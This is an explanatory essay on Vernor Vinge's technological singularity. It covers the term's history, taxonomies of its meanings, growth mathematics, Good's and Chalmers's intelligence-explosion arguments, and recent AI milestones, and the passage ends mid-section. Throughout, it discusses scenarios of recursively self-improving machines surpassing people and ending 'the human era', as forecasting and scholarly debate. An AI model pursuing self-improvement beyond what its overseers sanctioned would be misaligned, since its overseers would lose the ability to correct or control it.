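# Vernor Vinge's technological singularity and the case for growth that dwarfs all previous scale

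## What a technological singularity is supposed to be

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history at which minds greater than human take over the work of making progress and people's current models of the future stop working. This version of the idea comes from Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American mathematician and science-fiction novelist. He taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000, then left to write full time, according to Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI 'Singularity,' has died*. The best-known statement of the idea is his 1993 essay. In its abstract, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended." Superhuman intelligence here means a mind, however it is built, that clearly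 exceeds the best human minds at intellectual work.

A related argument in economics does not require greater-than-human intelligence. If machines could do the work that people do, and factories could produce those machines like any other product, output might grow fast enough to dwarf everything the world had produced before. Vinge thought a singularity was likely, but he also thought the time after it could be "pretty bad".

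### Where the word comes from

The first known use of "singularity" for a turning point in technology is in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir of the mathematician by his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be heading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

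That sentence is the only record of the remark. It is an undated paraphrase, and the word "singularity" may have been either von Neumann's or Ulam's. It doesn't mention thinking machines, although von Neumann devoted much of his later work to computers and the theory of automata. The British mathematician I. J. Good added the machines in 1965, when he coined the term "intelligence explosion" for a series of machines that each design a more capable successor.

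Vinge said in a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus* that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes that interview and lists his column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a popular science magazine, as the earliest printed use. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls the column "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". In it, he predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history will then go through a change as hard to see into as the "knotted space-time" at the center of a black hole.

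In part of the column, Vinge complained as a novelist that realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future had become impossible. He wrote that an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

Vinge discussed the idea at greater length ten years later, in a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored with the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also distinguished his view from that of von Neumann, who seemed to him to be thinking of "normal progress". For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed.

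The *Locus* interview makes the difference between Ulam's and Vinge's ideas clearer. Ulam's sentence is about the pace of change, which human inventors alone could in principle produce. Vinge is concerned with who does the inventing, because once the creative impetus no longer comes from people, what follows is in some sense unknowable to them.

### A borrowed word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved. The function 1/x has one at zero, where it goes to infinity. A function can also have a singularity where it stays finite. The absolute value of x, whose graph is a V, has a corner at zero and therefore no definite slope there, so methods that work everywhere else fail at that point.

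In physics, an example of a singularity is the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity break down. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, quotes Stephen Hawking as writing that at a singularity "our ability to predict the future would break down", and credits Vinge with applying the metaphor to human events.

Vinge had both the mathematical and the physical senses of the word in mind. In slides for a conference, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) described the mathematical sense as a place where "some regularity property is lost", though not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite. Vinge described the physical sense as a place where the rules profoundly change and what lies beyond is harder to know than what came before. Replying to critics in 1998, Vinge had similarly described the idea as a place where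 "a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description has to take over. In the same replies, Vinge conceded that the word's greatest weakness was its suggestion of something going infinite, and spoke favorably of an alternative, "the transcendence".

Vinge's singularity is still sometimes misread as a prediction of infinite progress. Hut (2017), in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, argues that predictions of a technological singularity are as wrong as predictions of singularities in physics, because a calculation that ends in division by zero is a sign that some new law or regularity is about to set in. This is a sound objection to infinite progress but not to Vinge, since a new regime with different rules is close to what he meant by the word. A more useful question about his claim is which model is supposed to fail, and why.

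### One word, several claims

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) complained that conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. To have the idea discussed more carefully, Hanson invited 34 people to write comments. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and an open discussion followed on an email list for two weeks in September 1998. The comments later appeared together as Brin and others' *Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

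The philosopher Nick Bostrom's contribution begins by taking the word apart. Bostrom found at least three distinct things that people meant by it, and gave each a name:

- **Verticality**: a point in time at which technological development becomes extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence**: the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- **Unpredictability**: a point beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

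Bostrom observed that Vinge seemed to believe that progress would become extremely fast, that superhuman AI would arrive, and that people would be able to predict little about the world afterwards. He thought it was unclear whether all three claims belonged to the definition of a singularity. If the first two came true but people could still predict a fair amount, one could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge had been wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people would stop talking past each other.

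The three claims can be separated. Bostrom's example was nanotechnology, meaning machines that build almost anything molecule by molecule. If it arrived without superhuman intelligence, progress would be very fast by present standards, but Bostrom would not expect a singularity, because designing complicated products would still be slow and difficult. Vinge agreed, and expected progress in such a world to level off. In the same reply, Vinge called verticality "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence and defended two statements as the core. The first was that superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for some years more. The second was that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", which is a much milder claim than Bostrom's Unpredictability. The main dispute of 1998 was whether even this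 milder claim holds, which is a separate question from whether superhuman minds will exist.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who also took part, had sorted the meanings differently. The writer Damien Broderick reports in Brin's collection that Sandberg's three were the transcension, the inflexion point and the prediction horizon. In the transcension, humanity changes into something completely different and unknowable through augmentation or by copying minds into computers. The prediction horizon, or "wall", is the date after which events become too strange for people to foresee or understand, which is the same idea as Bostrom's Unpredictability.

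The inflexion point is the odd one out, because it is where progress starts to slow. Suppose that there is only a limited amount of useful knowledge to find, K, and that the amount already found, X, grows according to

dX/dt = r(K − X)X

where r is a constant. While X is small, knowledge grows almost exponentially. As X nears K there is little left to discover and growth dies away. The curve is a long S, and the inflexion point is its middle, at X = K/2, where discoveries come thickest and begin to thin out. Someone standing near that point would be living through the fastest progress in all of history, past or future. So two people can both say that the singularity is near while one expects runaway acceleration and the other expects the end of it.

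Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings of the term: accelerating change, technology that improves itself, an intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, a prediction horizon, a shift to a new form of social or biological organisation, a crisis brought on by too much complexity, an inflexion point, and infinite progress in finite time. Few people, if any, consider the last plausible. Sandberg credits Bostrom with first noticing the main groupings, which Sandberg gives as accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. Sandberg also complains that the word "singularity" has led some people to assume that a technological singularity needs a mathematical infinity, and so to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

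According to AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to the risks of AI, writers have used the word "singularity" inconsistently, and researchers working on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) no longer use it much.

### Doublings, and doublings that come faster

Much of the argument depends on whether growth is linear, exponential or super-exponential. A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in every period, like a wall that gets a metre longer each year. It grows exponentially if it gains the same percentage in every period, like money at compound interest. Its doubling time, the time it takes to become twice as large, then stays the same. For a growth rate r the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + r), or about 23 years at 3% a year and a little over two and a half years at 30%. Growth is super-exponential if the percentage rate itself rises without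 limit, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before and the quantity eventually overtakes every exponential.

Here are three invented quantities that all start at 1:

| Year | Linear (adds 1 each decade) | Exponential (doubles each decade) | Super-exponential (×2 in the first decade, then ×4, ×8, ×16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 30 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
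| 40 | 5 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Doubling time | 10 years, then 20, then 40 | 10 years throughout | 10 years, then 5, about 3.3 and 2.5 |

All three columns show the same number at year 10. Someone with only the first decade of data, and some measurement error, would struggle to tell which column matched their data.

Under ordinary exponential growth, each doubling period produces roughly as much as all earlier periods combined, which can sound like a singularity. Suppose a brickworks makes 1 million bricks in its first decade, 2 million in its second, 4 million in its third and 8 million in its fourth. In the fifth decade it makes 16 million, more than the 15 million it made in the first four. The pattern continues because the sum 1 + 2 + 4 + … is always one less than the next term. It holds whether doubling takes one year or a thousand, and even a bank deposit at 3% interest doubles about every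 23 years, so growth that dwarfs its own past is weak evidence of anything unusual.

A steady exponential also has no special moment in it. Broderick called the singularity "the Spike" because a graph of exponential progress seems to stay nearly flat and then turn sharply upward. Where it seems to turn depends on the scale of the vertical axis. Doubling the axis's range moves the bend one doubling time later, and on a logarithmic axis the graph is a straight line. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity" while describing the transition as part of "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point. If progress is exponential, the shape of the curve can't show that the singularity is happening now rather than ten years ago. Dating it requires some other criterion, such as the arrival of minds that outdo human ones.

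According to the singularity claim, the doublings also come faster and faster. Vinge speaks of "an exponential runaway", but the essay describes a stronger process, in which greater-than-human minds create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". If each generation improves on the last by the same factor and takes less time to build, growth is super-exponential. It need not become infinite, and it never does in the right-hand column of the table, although it would by a fixed date if build times shrank fast enough. Shorter build times alone do not guarantee super-exponential growth. If each generation took half as long to build as the one before but brought only half the percentage gain, the growth rate would stay roughly the same, and growth would be ordinary exponential growth.

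## Vinge's 1993 argument, step by step

Vinge wrote his 1993 essay as a talk, not as a formal argument. Put in order, its steps are these:

1. Technology could produce a greater-than-human mind in at least four ways, and one success is enough.
2. Three of the four depend largely on computer hardware, which has improved steadily for decades. If that continues, the first such mind will arrive within about thirty years.
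3. Once greater-than-human minds drive progress, progress will be much faster.
4. That progress will include making still greater minds, at shorter and shorter intervals.
5. The result will be a change as large as the rise of humans within the animal kingdom.

Vinge concludes that soon after the first superhuman mind appears, people will have to discard their models of the future, and the human era will end.

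Vinge supports the first two steps with a survey of research and a trend in hardware, and steps 3 and 5 with analogies to evolution. For step 4, he quotes Good on the intelligence explosion but adds hardly any support. He writes only that "there seems no reason why" faster progress would not include better minds, which leaves doubters to supply a reason.

### Four routes to a greater mind

The best-known route is artificial intelligence, meaning computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Vinge thought the real dispute was whether people could build a machine equal to a human. If they could, he had little doubt that they could build a better one shortly afterwards. He called this "only a small leap" in a 1995 interview with *Wired*, but didn't argue for it there or in the 1993 paper.

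Another route is a large computer network that "wakes up", together with its users, as a single superhuman entity. Vinge thought in 1993 that the internet was progressing faster than anything else on his list and might bring the singularity first. His evidence was Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups where computer administrators helped one another. He suspected that without this help, the computers of the day would break down under their own complexity.

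The third possibility is that interfaces between people and computers become so close that the users could reasonably be called superhuman. Vinge grouped this with networks as "intelligence amplification" and expected it to be much easier than pure AI, because the hardest problems of building a mind are already solved in humans. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. He suggested allowing human-computer teams in chess tournaments to find out what they could do.

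The fourth route, biology, is the only one that doesn't depend heavily on computer hardware. Vinge said little about improving the brain directly, and later he sometimes treated it as a branch of intelligence amplification. He also added another candidate, "Digital Gaia", in which so many objects contain tiny networked processors that the whole system becomes superhuman. When Vinge ranked the possible outcomes in September 1998, he put a very sudden takeoff from such a system first and no singularity at all second.

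In notes for a talk to AI researchers, Vinge (2010) called the breadth of these projects one of the strongest arguments that a singularity is likely. The argument's strength depends on whether the routes can fail separately. Suppose each of four routes has a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 76% if they are independent, but it may be no better than 30% if all four depend on solving the same problem. Vinge's routes are somewhere in between, since three of them need both better hardware and software that can manage enormous complexity.

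### The hardware trend

Vinge took his trend from *Mind Children* (1988), a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. To turn the trend into a date, he also needed to know how far computers fell short of a brain, and researchers disagreed widely about that. At a workshop in August 1992, a minority thought the largest computers were within three orders of magnitude (a factor of 1,000) of the brain's power. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, which could put the gap at ten orders of magnitude.

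If computing power doubles every two years, a gap of three orders of magnitude closes in about 20 years and a gap of ten in about 66. From a 1992 start, parity comes in 2012 or 2058. Moravec's range runs from 2002 to 2032, close to Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030.

Vinge expected the software to take many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. The weakest part of step 2 is that he had no trend from which to predict software progress. Hardware trends can help estimate when a superhuman machine will become affordable, but not when anyone will know how to build it. In 2010 Vinge reported that hardware still seemed to be on Moravec's track, and he kept his predicted dates.

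### Testing ideas in the world and in the head

The analogy behind step 3 starts with natural selection. Suppose the climate turns cold. Animals with thin coats die or leave fewer young, and after many generations the species has thick coats. Natural selection tests every design on living animals, so in Vinge's phrase, "the world acts as its own simulator".

A person facing the same winter can imagine going through it in thin clothes, reject the idea in a moment, and sew a coat before the snow comes. Vinge says this ability to run "what if's" in the head lets people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He argues that machines running such simulations much faster still would enter a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

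The analogy makes step 3 plausible, because testing ideas in a mind instead of in the world has already sped up invention enormously once, and a better simulator might do so again. But a simulation is limited by the knowledge that goes into it. The person with the needle already knows what cold does to a body. When the relevant facts are unknown, someone still has to go and find them out.

*Thinkism*, an essay in The Technium by Kevin Kelly, the *Wired* editor who had interviewed Vinge, objects to the idea of a sudden singularity mainly because experiments take time. "Thinkism" is Kelly's name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that thought alone won't reveal how cells age, because that takes experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles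 without a collider. Faster computers can simulate a cell, but people then have to check the simulation against real cells, which take time to grow.

If a project needs eight months of thinking and four months of waiting for cultures to grow, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster would finish it in just over four months, about a third of the original time. That is still a great gain, and Kelly agrees that a superhuman AI would speed up science. His objection weakens Vinge's suggestion that the old rules might go "in the blink of an eye" much more than it weakens the claim that progress would be faster. It is also weak for mathematics and much of programming, where there are no cultures to wait for.

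The comparison is also weak because thinking replaced trial by death with a different kind of trial, whereas the machines in Vinge's analogy do what people already do, only faster. It isn't obvious that speed alone would create a gap like the one between humans and animals. Vinge recognized this problem and distinguished minds that are only faster from deeper ones.

### The rise of humankind as a precedent

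Vinge admits in the essay that he has "only analogies to point to" for the period just after a singularity, and he chooses the rise of humankind. He later used the same analogy to estimate speed. In extracts in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, he reasons that early humans could bring about change orders of magnitude faster than other animals, so a system equally far beyond humans might run away in a similar way. He imagines a research group whose experiment finally works and transforms the world within hours. He also mentions Slammer, a computer worm that spread across the internet within minutes in 2003.

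Neither precedent supports Vinge's timescale of hours. The rise of humans may suggest how much faster the new minds would be than the old ones, but it took many thousands of years. Slammer spread quickly because it only had to copy itself onto machines that people had already built and connected.

By 2010 Vinge had come to think that the Cambrian explosion might be a closer match than the rise of humans. In the Cambrian explosion, about half a billion years ago, a great variety of complex new forms of life appeared over millions of years. He thought the coming era might produce as much variety in decades. This precedent suggests that many kinds of mind would appear together, rather than one new kind that comes to dominate the rest, as the rise of humans suggests. Vinge left open whether the first arrivals would block the others. There are examples of both in evolution, so it can't settle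 which to expect.

### If nothing wakes up

Vinge also described in 1993 what would happen if the singularity never came. Perhaps the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose were right that machines could not have minds, or perhaps neurons were far more powerful than most researchers thought. In that case, improvements in hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because designers could not automate their increasingly complex work. People would have some very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up". The period would probably look like a golden age, but progress would end.

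Vinge compared this to the future that the molecular biologist Gunther Stent predicted in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969). Stent's reasons were quite different, as the Caltech professors Dickerson and Delbruck explain in their reviews of the book. Stent thought that progress comes from a drive to control the world, which parents pass on when life is insecure, and that progress gradually removes this drive by making life secure. He also thought that the arts had almost no rules left to break and that chemistry and biology would soon run out of deep problems.

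Dickerson objected that history contradicts the idea. Farming freed many people from the daily struggle for food, but they did not become idle. The surplus supported craftsmen, then cities and writing. This is a good reply to Stent's account of motivation, but it doesn't answer Vinge's version, in which people want to go on and can't. According to Vinge, Stent himself said that the development of greater-than-human intelligence would be enough to overturn his forecast.

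Vinge's own worry was software. In 1998 Vinge proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", Moore's law being the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. It holds that the most a software system can achieve, E, grows only with the logarithm of the power of its hardware, H:

E = c log H

where c is a constant. Each doubling of H then adds the same fixed amount to E, so exponential growth in hardware buys only linear growth in what software can do. Vinge did not claim that this was true, and he admitted that he had no measure of a software system's effectiveness. He offered it as the explanation that analysts might give in 2050 if no singularity had come.

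He also suggested how to tell in advance which outcome was likely. If programmers kept designing large systems as engineers do, by specifying each part, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If the most powerful systems became more like animals, unpredictable and not fully designed, the world was probably heading for a singularity. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, listed "training/teaching" as one form programming might then take. This part of his forecast held up well, as neural networks took over AI in the 2010s, and their makers train them on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line.

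*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) gives the fullest account of how the singularity could fail to happen, in a scenario called the "Age of Failed Dreams". Ever larger software projects collapse, and some have to be abandoned. Customers stop paying for faster chips because no one can use them properly, so manufacturers slow down and Moore's law fails, although physics would still allow improvement. Materials research then stagnates, partly for lack of better computers. By 2040 the singularity still hasn't happened, and elderly enthusiasts in old people's homes are asking where it is.

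He sketched three futures that might follow:

- **A Return to MADness**: nations under environmental stress go back to nuclear stand-offs (MAD is short for mutually assured destruction), and one "bad afternoon" ruins civilisation.
- **The Golden Age**: a smaller population settles into a long, prosperous peace, much as in Stent's forecast.
- **The Wheel of Time**: disasters knock civilisation down and it recovers, over and over.

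He found the last much more plausible than the Golden Age. Even so, he began the talk by saying that a singularity within a few decades was still the most likely outcome, according to the Long Now Foundation's summary, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007). He explored the alternatives because his hosts had asked for a talk on long-term thinking, and a singularity would make long-term planning pointless.

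### What the 1998 version drops

In 1998, Vinge defended a much more modest position than the five steps. He claimed that superhuman intelligence is plausible and that it would make progress harder to understand. This position keeps the possibility from step 1 and a mild form of step 5, but drops the thirty-year date and the claims that progress will be much faster and that each new mind will come sooner than the last.

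Vinge still believed those things, and in the same month he ranked a sudden takeoff first among the outcomes. But someone could accept the 1998 thesis and still expect superhuman minds to speed up progress only modestly. This reduced version is easier to defend because it makes fewer claims, and a missed date would not count against it.

### The dates in December 2026

The thirty years Vinge allowed in his abstract ended in March 2023, and no superhuman mind existed then. But Vinge predicted only the "technological means" to create one, so a defender could reply that the necessary computers and methods were already in place. Nobody can check that until such a mind exists. Vinge's window for its arrival, 2005 to 2030, has four years left.

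The best evidence that Vinge may still be right comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis is a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran all 175,187 files through Lean's own proof checker. He also ran a second, independently written checker on the roughly 1.5 million declarations (definitions and proved statements) that the theorems depend on. Neither checker found an error.

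It is less clear which of Vinge's routes this proof belongs to. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a report in *Quanta* that the proof took months of repeated work under expert guidance. That sounds like the human–computer teams that Vinge wanted to allow in chess tournaments. *Quanta* contrasted the proof with 377 results that OpenAI had released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Those results fit the AI route better. The simulation analogy should work best in mathematics, since a proof needs no experiments, so success there is weaker evidence of how soon machines will outdo people in biology or engineering.

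The proof also bears on Vinge's 1998 claim that progress will become less understandable. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and *Quanta* expected mathematicians to accept the result before anyone understood it. But a 76,000-line version, more than 200 times shorter than the original, appeared five days later, and Rubinstein was able to check that too. The proof may be slow to understand but not beyond human understanding.

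### The symptoms

Vinge listed signs he expected as a singularity approached. One was automation "replacing higher and higher level jobs", which would leave the truly productive work to an ever smaller elite. Ordinary professional work is a better test of this than proving famous conjectures, though few jobs are higher-level than that. The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. This sign is present and growing quickly, although the best agent still fails on more than half of the projects.

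A second sign was "true technological unemployment". In 1998 Vinge specified that it had to be persistent, not just jobs moving to new sectors. The United States shows little of it so far. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America, though hiring had stalled and payrolls shrank by 6,000. *Fortune* reported in December that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, in a labour force of more than 160 million. Goldman also estimated that construction work tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend, which looks like the movement between sectors that Vinge meant to exclude. Company statements are a poor guide to how many jobs AI has eliminated, since a firm may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or may hire fewer people without announcing it. But unemployment on the scale Vinge had in mind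 would be hard to miss in the national figures.

The last symptom was that ideas would spread faster and even radical ones would soon become commonplace. Vinge's only evidence was his impression that ideas which once took decades to reach the wider culture now took about eighteen months, and he joked that he might just be losing his imagination with age. There is no proper measurement from 1993 to compare with today. The Riemann proof is mixed evidence. Dozens of people had compiled the code within about a day of its release, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expects that extracting its ideas will take years.

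## Why smarter machines might build still smarter ones

Vinge's argument depends on the step he hardly argued for, in which greater-than-human minds create greater minds still. Good had already given the reasoning in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and it is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
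2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and so on. This is the intelligence explosion.

Good spelled out the first three steps. He left the repetition implicit, as the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

Step 4 does not yet follow, because a machine that designs better than people do may still be unable to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplies the missing argument in a 2010 paper, *The Singularity*. Suppose people built the first machine that designs better than they do. It can design something more intelligent than any machine people can design, and people designed it, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor.

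This shows that each machine can be better than the last, but it doesn't show by how much. The sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 also rises at every step but never gets past 2.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers defines three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after that, and AI++ soon after AI+.

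Each premise of Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters", which are wars, bans, lack of interest or anything else that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still reject Vinge's dates, or his suggestion that the change might come in the blink of an eye.

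Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to copy, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise depends on an "extendible method", his term for a way of making intelligence that its makers can easily improve. Human reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at conceiving children does not make them more intelligent, but a learning program probably is, because programmers can nearly always improve a program.

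The third premise needs the most support. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion. He thought this thesis was the most promising place to attack the argument. When he replied to 26 commentaries on the paper, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the thesis.

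### Gains that grow and gains that fade

Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. What happens next depends on how each percentage gain compares with the one before. Here are three cases, with the first machine's intelligence set at 1:

| Generation | Each gain is 1.1 times the last (10%, 11%, 12.1% …) | Each gain is the same (10%, 10%, 10% …) | Each gain is 0.9 times the last (10%, 9%, 8.1% …) |
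|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 134 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| 30 | about 178,000 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Eventual level | no limit | no limit | about 2.65 |

The proportionality thesis requires only the pattern in the middle column. It also needn't hold forever, because equal gains of 10% produce a hundredfold increase after 49 generations. In Chalmers's own example of failure, the gains shrink faster than in the right-hand column. They run 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, and the total levels off only about 21% above the starting point.

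But shrinking gains can still add up to a lot if the first one is large. If the first gain is 50% and each later gain is 0.9 times the last, intelligence levels off at about 87 times its starting level. Intelligence can even rise without limit while the percentage gains shrink, as it does if each machine adds the same fixed amount, giving 1, 1.1, 1.2 and so on. So diminishing returns alone don't rule out machines far beyond human level. The table also counts generations, not years. Whether the process is sudden depends on how long each generation takes, which the next section covers.

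All of these figures assume that "10% more intelligent" has a definite meaning. Chalmers admits that for almost any scale on which the argument works, there is another on which it fails. On a logarithmic scale, for example, each machine in the middle column scores a fixed amount higher than the last, so the percentage gains shrink even though the machines are the same. Whether returns to intelligence diminish is therefore partly a conceptual question, and no experiment can answer it until people agree on a scale.

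Chalmers avoids relying on a general notion of intelligence by basing the argument on two narrower abilities. The first must be self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with even more. Programming might be an example. The second can be any ability people care about, such as the ability to do science, but it must increase along with the first. Whether these conditions hold is an empirical question. Chalmers finds the second condition more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

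### A faster mind, more minds or a better mind

In 1993, Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity," a human-level mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity," a better mind, though he found it hard to say exactly what the latter would be like. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would pass in about nine hours, but the dog would presumably still be unable to understand human ideas such as fractions.

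Some arguments for a singularity support only the weak kind, in which minds get faster but not better. Chalmers quotes a 1996 essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, supposes that computing speed doubles with every two years of research. Once the researchers are programs, faster computers make them work faster, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and treats it as logically independent of an intelligence explosion. He stipulates that speed alone doesn't count as intelligence, so his own argument, like Good's, is about better minds.

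Vinge's essay mixes weak and strong superhumanity. His comparison with natural selection concerns running simulations "at much higher speeds", which is weak superhumanity. But his conclusion that the new minds would surpass humans as humans surpass animals depends on strong superhumanity.

Ord points out that recent models of AI that improves AI tend to measure how efficiently an AI system uses computing power. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, but the researchers are no cleverer. He calls this a labour explosion. He regards such models as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making better minds, but he says that a model of an intelligence explosion is still missing.

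Vinge's example of a dog mind run at high speed is a good reason to distinguish speed from depth of thought, but it doesn't show that speed is useless. Dogs make no intellectual progress in a thousand years, whereas humans developed calculus, genetics and computers in the last thousand. If ordinary human researchers could eventually work out how to build a better mind, faster or more numerous researchers should do it sooner.

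### Better designers with harder problems

In the 1998 discussion, Hanson objected that people who expect an explosion imagine an engineer whose task is always to become 1% smarter, and assume that the task never gets harder. But designers usually make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, yet each extra year of school eventually adds less to their productivity. Average IQ scores rose greatly over the twentieth century, but the rise did not accelerate. Computers made engineers much more capable for decades, yet Moore's law did not speed up. Hanson's explanation was that "while engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder."

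Chalmers answers that a 10% gain in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to a next gain of more than 10%. He cites Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science. Chalmers suggests that Turing's design ability was only a little greater than an average person's, but that this was enough for him to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important.

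The Turing example is weak, as the philosopher David Thorstad shows in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). It comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, so it isn't evidence that high returns last. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. There is also no clear reason to call the gap between Turing and an average person small.

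Yudkowsky's better reply is that in all of Hanson's examples, human brains stayed much the same while the problems got harder. Engineers had better tools, but they were not designing better engineers. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asks what happens when a mind can use its gains to improve itself further, and looks for evidence in human evolution. Human brains are three to four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and natural selection kept favouring larger brains for a few million years. He infers that returns to better brains did not fall off sharply over that range.

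That is some evidence against an early ceiling. It is weaker evidence of how hard a designer would find each improvement, and brains may not fully explain what humans have achieved since. Hanson argued in 1998 that general language, together with many powerful skills, enabled the human explosion by letting inventions spread quickly.

Yudkowsky and Hanson had debated this at length in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project might improve its system so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations by many teams, who would copy and trade them, so that no project got far ahead. Much of the debate was about what counts as evidence. Hanson wanted to use ideas that economists had tested against past growth. Yudkowsky thought past growth was a poor guide because none of it came from minds redesigning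 themselves. Measurements of AI systems doing AI research could settle this in a way that more history of human research can't.

The history of computer chips supports both of them. Thorstad cites economists who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going by putting in far more labour and capital, so Hanson was right that the problems got harder. But doubling every two years for those 43 years multiplies the number of components on a chip by about three million. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, the available research labour could have grown far faster than the difficulty. The comparison is rough, since two researchers seldom get twice as much done as one, and programs would still have needed people to build the chip factories. But it shows that harder problems slow the loop only if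 difficulty rises faster than the ability to deal with it.

### Why people have not done this already

Max More, a philosopher who also took part in the 1998 discussion, was sure that AI would reach human level one day but doubted that much would quickly follow. "After all, we already have human-level intelligence in humans," he wrote, and cognitive scientists had not used it to make people smarter. He saw no reason why human-level machines should do better. He argued that running them faster would not help much without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence, and that a community of people can already divide up the thinking. Fast thinkers would also have to wait for experiments, as Kelly later argued, and work with slower people and organisations.

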